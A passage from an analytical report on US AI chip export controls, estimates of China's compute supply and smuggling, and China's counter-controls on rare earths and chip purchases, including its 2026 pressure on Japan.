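Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition these licences would give relief from. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that BIS has not explained what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no licence when the 90 days end.

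BIS also maintains that some of this was already illegal. It says the 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" from an embargoed country always applied when such a company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the ban to report themselves. This reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access but that Congress has not passed. A court might take that support as a sign that BIS did not already have the authority.

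### Chip designers and model weights

A manufacturer such as TSMC cannot always tell who is behind a design. BIS therefore presumes that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless its designer has "approved" or "authorised" status or the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November rule removes two ways of showing otherwise when the designer, or its parent company, is in one of the countries with destination controls. It also requires a factory or packaging company to get a licence before shipping a controlled data-centre chip to any destination for a designer with neither status.

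Only designers based in Taiwan or in certain countries, most of them US partners, can be authorised. Israel is not among them, so Israeli designers of these chips need full approval. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that authorised status lapses 180 days after a designer applies for approval, so a slow decision by BIS could interrupt a company's production.

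The new rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable hardware. BIS listed the weights of certain advanced closed models as controlled technology in January 2025 but never enforced the control. The new rule instead controls models indirectly, by restricting the computing power that companies from embargoed countries can use to train and run them.

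### Which choices are discretionary

Officials have little discretion in calculating a chip's total processing performance (TPP), but they have a lot in most of the other decisions and can use those as threats or offers.

| Choice | Who makes it | Recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries need licences | The Commerce Secretary, in consultation with the Secretary of State or the national security adviser | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil added in November 2026 |
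| Which organisations go on the Entity List | A committee of several departments, chaired by Commerce | Dispute over Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company |
| Whether to send an is-informed letter | BIS | H20 chips, chip-design software and ethane in 2025 |
| How to review applications | BIS | Case-by-case review for the H200 |
| How fast to answer | BIS and the reviewing departments | Backlog of thousands of applications in 2025 |
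| Whether to enforce or suspend a rule | BIS | Suspension of the 50 per cent ownership rule |

The 2018 export control act lets BIS make such changes without the public notice that most American regulations require, and it exempts them from much of the usual court review. A company could still argue that the act does not cover services such as renting out computing power.

Licensing delays can hold up exports without any new rule. In October 2025 an American lobbying group, the National Foreign Trade Council, complained that the Commerce Department had slowed and at times halted its work on licences, especially for Chinese customers. Reuters' *US business lobby urges Trump to end new curbs on exports to China* (2025) had earlier attributed the backlog to turmoil at the agency. Applicants and foreign governments may find it hard to tell whether a delay is meant as pressure or results from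 disorganisation.

The November rule adds to this discretion because BIS will judge data-centre applications case by case and has not published the factors it will weigh. BIS has also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or Entity List designations, which would bring trade policy into a dispute over chips.

The same freedom weakens any assurance BIS gives. South Korean companies with chip factories in China had standing permission to import American equipment, but in August 2025 BIS announced that it would end this permission. It promised to grant licences for keeping the existing factories running, but not for expanding or upgrading them. The companies now depend on BIS honouring that promise.

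### The dispute between the Treasury and Commerce

BIS normally writes export rules, but its announcement of the November rule included an unusual disclaimer that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

The split had become public a few days earlier. On 13 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Megaspeed has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and US authorities have investigated whether it helped Chinese companies obtain them illegally. It denies wrongdoing. "Commerce has the pen," Bessent said, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's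 Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

Under the regulations, the committee that controls the Entity List can add a name by majority vote. Bessent's complaint suggests that in practice Commerce can hold up a listing that other departments support.

The reasons are less certain. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* cites an Axios report that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, but that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, resisted. Lutnick reportedly warned that tighter restrictions could start a trade war with China. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* gives a similar account of his motives. Both accounts rely on anonymous officials, some of whom may have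 wanted to blame Lutnick. Commerce denies that Bessent confronted him about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room.

If the account of Lutnick's motives is right, Commerce was holding back a security measure to protect relations with Beijing, while other departments wanted to use it to deny China technology. Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to a CBS News report cited in Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

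## What chip controls have done to China's computing supply and to sellers

China has far less AI compute than the United States, but more than legal chip imports alone would provide. Chinese companies also use domestic chips, smuggled chips and data centres abroad. Estimates of China's total compute differ mainly because researchers count different parts of this supply.

Most researchers count chips in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak calculating speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. This measure leaves out memory and software, which also affect how much work a chip does.

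### China's share of world compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest estimate, that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips these companies own, but not smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad. The same database gives China about 11 per cent if compute is measured by electricity use, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. The higher share fits the lower efficiency of the chips China can get.

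Epoch AI has also traced chips through customs records and estimates of domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. Its earlier count of large GPU clusters, from May 2025, put China's share at 15 per cent and the United States' at about three-quarters. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on China as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

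ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count everything Chinese companies can use, wherever it is:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
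| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14 per cent of the 20 million that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers. A second ChinaTalk analyst separately estimated how much compute China's models would need and reached about the same figure. Still, ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

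### How far the permitted chips lag

American rules also limit the quality of the chips that China can buy. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. A fixed limit therefore becomes stricter over time. In three years the best chip's speed grows by a factor of

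2^(3 ÷ 1.43) ≈ 4.3

while the limit stays where it was.

They put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, and calculated that the latest loosening of the rules could shrink it to 3.54. These numbers fit a comparison of Nvidia's B300, at about 56,000 TPP, with the H20 and then the H200:

56,000 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 23.6

56,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 3.54

The H20 is better for some work than one would expect from the first number. Training depends heavily on calculating speed, but inference (running a finished model to answer users) often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. The H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers the chip arguably better than the H100 for inference.

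US approvals of chip sales to China have so far done little to narrow the computing gap. Washington approved 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. In July an official told Congress that very few had shipped, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s.

### What limits Huawei

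Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 of them in 2025. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips will be equivalent to about 23 million. Huawei would then produce

0.88 ÷ 23 ≈ 3.8 per cent

as much compute as Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty the figure reaches only 6 per cent.

The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate by adding up how many chips each source of memory could support:

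- 750,000 chips with slower memory that Chinese manufacturers can supply;
- 430,000 with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or obtained through smuggling by the end of 2025;
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 with other smuggled HBM.

Only 16 per cent of the chips would therefore use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted their sale to China in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026, so the control would take about two years to have its full effect.

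Huawei also used two little-known Chinese design firms to obtain processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, from TSMC in Taiwan, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. Internal US government estimates put Huawei's 2025 production capacity at 200,000 chips. Other estimates were 700,000 or more, but they included the TSMC dies, so the higher number is well above what China's own factories could make.

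Huawei now relies more on SMIC, which cannot buy EUV machines. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. SMIC also has to worry about yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall across a silicon wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In a simple model,

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

Huawei cut each of the two dies in its main chip from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to raise the yield, the share of dies that work. If SMIC's wafers had 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an invented figure), the change would raise the yield from 26 to 45 per cent. Smaller dies have less room for computing circuits, however. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

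With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI estimates, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. It splits the gap into two parts, how much usable HBM each company has and how much compute it gets from each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

In this forecast, memory becomes much less of a problem for Huawei, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. Under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

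Huawei tries to compensate by linking many more chips together, and plans systems of up to 15,488 chips in late 2027. These systems could perform well if software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. For now, Huawei's sites are small by American standards. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

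### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates.

One estimate of chip smuggling to China, by Epoch AI, starts where chips leave legal supply chains. Epoch added up the allegations in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to account for claims that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents, but it was very uncertain because Epoch assumed that anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of diversion had come to light.

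The other estimate starts with the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume each handled, then added an allowance for buyers who did not use these sellers. The median estimate was 700,000.

Two unproven cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions. If either allegation proved badly wrong, the first estimate would fall sharply, though the second depends less on these cases.

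Other studies give similar totals, but they are not independent checks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch AI modelled the resale market in much the same way as CNAS.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But two countries' trade records can also differ for legitimate reasons, such as different methods of classifying goods or assigning their origin.

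The estimate for rented chips is even less reliable. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known project, including a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. It added ranges for data centres in other regions, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered arrangements. Until November 2026, most of this renting was legal, or BIS had at least let companies believe it was.

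The November rule affects remote access, which supplies more than a third of China's compute if ChinaTalk's estimate is right. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips. Samsung and TSMC have also halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they wait for licences.

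### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the arrest on 19 March of one of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025. Mint reports that the indictment does not name Super Micro and that the company says it is cooperating. No court has yet tested these allegations, but in a much smaller case involving a company called Hao Global, a plea deal supports the claim that 1,776 H100s reached China.

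The evidence is less developed against Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company at the centre of the dispute between the Treasury and Commerce departments. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing GPUs might have gone to China, but the discrepancy doesn't show where they went.

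The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the same month American and Singaporean officials inspected it. The US Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. The two departments confirmed this in November 2026 without announcing charges. Greenwood and Cameron (2026) report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore has been running its own inquiry since February 2025 into possible false declarations over server purchases.

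The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision, according to Tom's Hardware (*US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*). Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, and Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, was helping Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

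Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang is back as Nvidia CEO*. Six days later it unanimously reinstated him. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia reinstates Huang as CEO, shares surge* reports that the board had consulted senior US officials and concluded that his return posed no national security risk. Nvidia says a foreign intelligence effort targeted Huang, and its investigation continues. The company has also created a board committee on national security and export controls. The Justice Department's statement on Megaspeed did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

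### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in compute would suggest. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* forecast that they would probably match American capabilities that year, although the United States would keep its lead in total compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had briefly matched the best American models in February with its R1 model. By March 2026, Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent, according to a summary on BestHub of Stanford's AI Index. In November 2026, a group of US senators cited estimates that China's most advanced AI was six to nine months behind.

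A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. The United States has about 7.2 times as much of the compute added since 2022 as China does (72 per cent against 10). If American compute has grown at the world rate of 3.3-fold a year, the United States had China's present amount about

ln 7.2 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 1.65 years

ago, or 20 months. The models are only six to nine months apart, so Chinese developers are getting more from their compute, or concentrating more of it on their best models, or learning from work done elsewhere. National totals also include chips that have nothing to do with training frontier models.

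Compute may matter more for selling AI than for building one very good model, because a company needs chips for every customer it serves. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, though prices and the size of each market also affect that figure.

### What the controls have cost sellers

When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, it gave the company no grace period to fill existing orders. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chips had no other buyers, though the company sold about $650 million worth outside China the following quarter. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4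 billion that quarter, with none sold in China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in May 2025 that the controls had cut the company's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). By late 2026 Nvidia was reporting $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from licensed sales to China, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In the previous quarter, however, China had accounted for less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, partly because Beijing itself had discouraged purchases from the company.

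These figures overstate Nvidia's overall loss. Demand elsewhere has been so strong that the company could use much of the same manufacturing capacity to make chips for other customers. The H20 write-off was still a direct loss because Nvidia had already made those chips for the Chinese market.

Smaller exporters may have suffered more from slow decisions than from refusals. BIS took an average of 38 days to answer licence applications in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. In the March 2026 survey by CSIS, 56 per cent of companies reported average waits of over 180 days and 33 per cent reported waits of over 300. CSIS also asked about the consequences:

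| Effect of licensing delays | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Damaged relationships with existing customers | 62% |
| Lost customers to foreign competitors | 58% |
| Lost business | 54% |
| More than $10 million of exports held up | 42% |

More companies reported losing customers than losing business, which suggests that the percentages come from different groups of respondents. Companies with bad experiences may also have been more willing to respond. Even so, when a delay sends a customer to a foreign competitor, the American company loses the sale and the customer still gets what it wanted.

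### Do the controls slow China or speed up its substitutes?

Supporters argue that chip controls hold China back by limiting its compute. If so, Chinese chipmakers should be unable to fill the gap, Chinese developers should still want Nvidia's chips, and any chips the United States sells should add to China's supply rather than replace domestic ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

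DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. In *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. When Western chips are scarce, though, developers may train on slower Chinese ones at a higher cost.

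Critics reply that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to pay for substitutes they would otherwise ignore. If so, Chinese suppliers should gain market share and investment, while efficient software keeps Chinese models competitive. CSIS cites chip-design software as an example. When the United States restricted it in 2025, Beijing moved money to local developers, and developing substitutes remained urgent after Washington lifted the restriction a few weeks later.

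Chinese suppliers have gained market share, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. But Huawei took the lead after Nvidia's legal sales had stopped, so its larger share doesn't show that China has as much compute as it wants.

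The argument about software is better supported. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to DeepSeek, which built a competitive model cheaply by managing memory well and training on synthetic data. Such gains are not specific to China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the OLMo model matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. These techniques reduce the compute a good model needs, but American companies can use them on far more chips, so having more compute is still an advantage.

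The two sides also disagree about whether selling American chips would slow Huawei down. The Trump administration has argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington answers that Huawei lacks manufacturing capacity, not customers, because the United States and its allies restrict chipmaking equipment. It also expects Beijing to ensure that Huawei has customers no matter what Nvidia sells. Rhodium Group adds that if Washington relaxes its limits whenever Chinese chips improve, Beijing has another reason to improve them. These are good reasons to doubt that chip sales would stop China from replacing American chips with its own, but they don't show whether the controls sped up that shift.

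Settling that would require knowing what China would have had without the controls. One can estimate the direct effect of a single limit. ChinaTalk calculates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, worth only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If each had been an H100, China would have gained another

1,495,000 − 224,000 ≈ 1.27 million

H100-equivalents, almost half its estimated total. This is probably too high, because H100s cost more and were scarce, and customers who could buy them legally would have smuggled and rented less.

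The long-term effect on Chinese industry is much harder to estimate. China wanted to replace American technology well before October 2022, and its companies would have needed more chips after ChatGPT's success with or without the controls. There is also no similar country without controls to compare China with. The United States changed the rules repeatedly and left gaps that let China stockpile parts, so Rhodium Group judged in July 2025 that it was too early to call the controls a failure.

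Huawei's output after 2026 should indicate more clearly whether the controls are working, because its stock of foreign memory will have run out. Epoch AI expects output using only Chinese memory to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. A much higher figure without large-scale smuggling would strengthen the case that the controls are becoming less effective, but it would not show how quickly Huawei would have grown if Nvidia had been free to sell in China.

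## China's controls on minerals, chip purchases and technology

China has less computing power than the United States, but it refines most of the world's supply of several minerals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need. The government can withhold those minerals through an export licensing system much like the American one. It can also keep Chinese companies from buying American chips or selling their own AI technology abroad.

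### The export control law and its lists

Until 2020, several Chinese ministries ran export controls under their own rules. The Export Control Law of 17 October 2020 brought these controls into one framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020). Civilian agencies administer the controls with bodies under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. CSIS considers the law heavily modelled on the American system.

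The Commerce Ministry licenses exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Reuters' *China imposes export curbs on 20 Japanese firms over remilitarisation* (2026) counts about 1,100 of them. Exporters need a licence to send any of them to any country, whereas American licence requirements usually depend on both the item and the destination. The ministry therefore learns who buys each controlled mineral, and it can put pressure on one country by delaying licences for that country's suppliers, without announcing anything.

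The ministry also keeps lists of foreign organisations, including an unreliable entity list that it set up in September 2020. It can bar listed companies from trading with or investing in China if, for example, they cut off Chinese customers for non-commercial reasons. A supplier that obeys an American export control may therefore lose the Chinese market.

In October 2025 China announced export rules that covered goods made in other countries. A foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. China said it would decide case by case whether to license rare earths for making advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses. It suspended the rules after the truce, before most of them had taken effect.

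Most of the Chinese system has an American counterpart:

| American rule | Chinese rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Control list | BIS requires a licence and usually refuses it; China bans dual-use exports but allows applications in "special circumstances" |
| Unverified List, for buyers that BIS cannot check | Watch list | China requires an individual licence for each export and a written commitment about its use |
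| Limit on American content in foreign goods, usually 25 per cent | Limit on Chinese rare earths in foreign goods, 0.1 per cent | China's threshold is far lower, but the rule is suspended |
| Foreign direct product rule | Rule on goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology | The American rule is in force; China's is suspended |
| 50 per cent ownership rule | 50 per cent ownership rule | Both are suspended |
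| No close counterpart | Unreliable entity list | China can cut off a company's trade and investment, not just its supplies |

Article 48 of the Chinese law also allows China to retaliate with "equivalent measures" against a country that abuses export controls to harm it, according to China Justice Observer (2020). Article 44 makes foreigners abroad liable for violations.

A suspended rule can still be useful to Beijing. China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and if it lets the suspension lapse, the ban returns without a new announcement. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) quotes a Chinese scholar who calls this kind of option a "re-escalation switch".

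### Why minerals give leverage

China controls roughly 70 per cent of rare-earth production, according to an analyst quoted in Reuters' *Corporate Japan’s rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*. It has an even larger share of the later stages. In 2024 it did about nine-tenths of rare-earth refining and made a slightly higher share of rare-earth permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. A country that opens its own mine may therefore still need a Chinese refinery to process the ore.

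Withholding these materials can cost China very little. Manufacturers use yttrium, for instance, to coat jet-engine parts and the chambers in which chipmakers etch silicon. China sent Japan 888 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2025, according to Dünya's *Çin kritik metal sevkiyatını kıstı* (2026). 世界新聞網's *「釔供應僅能維持數月」 日求美敦促中國放寬稀土管制* gives a price of about $9 a kilogram inside China, which would make those shipments worth

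888,000 × $9 ≈ $8 million

Outside China, the price of yttrium has risen to $1,150 a kilogram. Yttrium is still a small part of the cost of a jet engine, but the manufacturer cannot finish the engine without it.

How soon a licence delay stops a factory depends mostly on the factory's stocks. China began requiring licences for seven rare earths on 4 April 2025. By 26 May, Suzuki had halted production of its Swift car in Japan, reportedly because it lacked parts containing these elements. Japanese users of yttrium have lasted much longer. China had nearly stopped shipping them yttrium oxide by December 2025, but in October 2026 Japanese officials were still warning of shortages to come around the end of the year.

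Replacing the supply with new mines takes far longer. The International Energy Agency found that mines opened in the 2010s took more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. Companies can usually build a refinery sooner, but separating the heavier rare earths is difficult. Japan helped finance the Australian miner Lynas after China restricted shipments in 2010, but Lynas did not produce separated dysprosium, a heavy rare earth used in magnets, until 2025. Japan still gets about 60 per cent of its rare-earth imports from China, according to Asia Financial's *Japan Says China's Dual-Use Export Ban is 'Unacceptable'*.

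Beijing may have other levers by the time its customers find new suppliers of rare earths. In October 2026 it announced controls on tunnel-boring machines, dredging equipment and drones. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* interprets them as part of a search for leverage beyond rare earths, and argues that the tunnelling controls would hurt India most because it is building heavily along its disputed border with China.

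### The pressure on Japan in 2026

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a finding that could allow a Japanese military response. China demanded a retraction, cut flights, suspended seafood imports and warned its citizens against travelling to Japan. On 6 January 2026 it also banned dual-use exports to Japan for military purposes (Liu, 2026, *China bans certain rare earths and other exports to Japan*).

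In February the Commerce Ministry put 20 Japanese organisations, including Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' shipbuilding and aero-engine divisions, on its control list. It put another 20, including Subaru, on its watch list. The ministry also prohibited people in other countries from passing Chinese dual-use goods to organisations on the control list.

Exports fell quickly. CSIS reports that in the first two months of the restrictions, Chinese exports of controlled products to Japan fell 43 per cent and rare-earth shipments fell 78 per cent. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* breaks down the trade data up to the early summer:

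| Material | Chinese exports to Japan in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dysprosium and terbium, for high-performance magnets | None |
| Molybdenum powder, for missile components | None |
| Antimonial lead, for bullets and car parts | None except in February |
| Some gallium products | None from January to April |
| Some tungsten products | None since February |
| Germanium and graphite | No significant change |

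This pattern partly supports China's claim that it was targeting Japan's military, but the cuts also affected materials with large civilian markets. Yttrium oxide shipments fell 98 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, to about 18 tonnes. Chinese customs data show no exports of terbium or dysprosium oxide to Japan in November and December 2025, before the ban. Officials may already have been holding back licences, although customers may not have ordered either material in those months.

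The harm to Japan's economy is harder to measure. Reuters found nearly 200 company filings in May and June that mentioned rare earths, and more than two-thirds said export controls were hurting or might hurt the business. Two of the companies, Citizen Watch and Omron, told Reuters that production had not suffered significantly. An economist at Nomura Research Institute estimated in January that a year-long ban would cost Japan 0.43 per cent of its GDP, and a three-month ban 0.11 per cent. Reuters puts the cost of the 2010 restrictions higher, at about 0.9 per cent.

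Beijing has not obtained the retraction. Takaichi won a landslide election in February and has continued to build up Japan's armed forces. When she visited Shenzhen in November 2026, she said there had been "no change whatsoever" in Japan's position on Taiwan, according to Khaleej Times' *Did China give Japan's Prime Minister Takaichi a frosty reception at APEC?* (2026). But she refused to say whether Japan would intervene in a conflict, calling the question hypothetical, which was more cautious than her original remark. President Xi Jinping shook her hand but would not hold a formal meeting.

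China may have made it harder for Takaichi to concede. It first demanded that she withdraw a remark, then said the controls were meant to stop Japan's "remilitarisation" and nuclear ambitions. AFP's *China says Japan must change ‘attitude’, after Xi snub of Takaichi* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman added on 20 November that Japan must adopt "a correct attitude on historical issues". Withdrawing the remark would do Takaichi serious political damage, and she could not be confident that it would bring the minerals back. China's rare-earth controls were more effective against Washington in 2025, when Beijing wanted relief from specific tariffs and export controls.

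The controls have worked better as a way to deny Japan supplies, since Japanese arms manufacturers have lost a direct source of several materials. The controls have also put pressure on the United States, which buys parts containing yttrium from Japan. In October the Japanese government asked the US government and American companies to help persuade China to relax the restrictions.

### Refusing to buy American chips

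China also has leverage as a customer, because the United States gains little from permitting a chip sale if Beijing blocks the purchase. American and Chinese negotiators did not discuss chip controls at their leaders' summit in May 2026, according to the US Trade Representative. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concludes that getting the controls relaxed is no longer a top priority for Beijing, because they force Chinese companies to work with Chinese chips.

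In July, Beijing slightly eased its limits on chip purchases, telling Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some of Nvidia's H200 chips if they applied and said how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be under 200,000 chips, less than half of what the companies had requested. Officials wanted them to use the H200s for training and to prefer Chinese chips for inference. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" but remained focused on self-sufficiency.

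The first deliveries came in August, but China required companies to keep most of the H200s that Washington had licensed for them outside the mainland, as James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports. By November about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute available to Chinese companies, this stock comes to

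600,000 ÷ 2.8 million ≈ 21 per cent

The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's licensed sales to China that quarter were $2.4 billion, which would mean a price of $4,000 a chip, far too low. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in other quarters or the stockpile is smaller than these people believed.

Prices in China suggest that developers still badly want the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, roughly three times its price a year earlier. Beijing is therefore putting its AI companies at a real disadvantage to guarantee customers for its chipmakers. That makes its indifference to American offers more credible, but the purchases it approved in July suggest that it will disadvantage them only up to a point.

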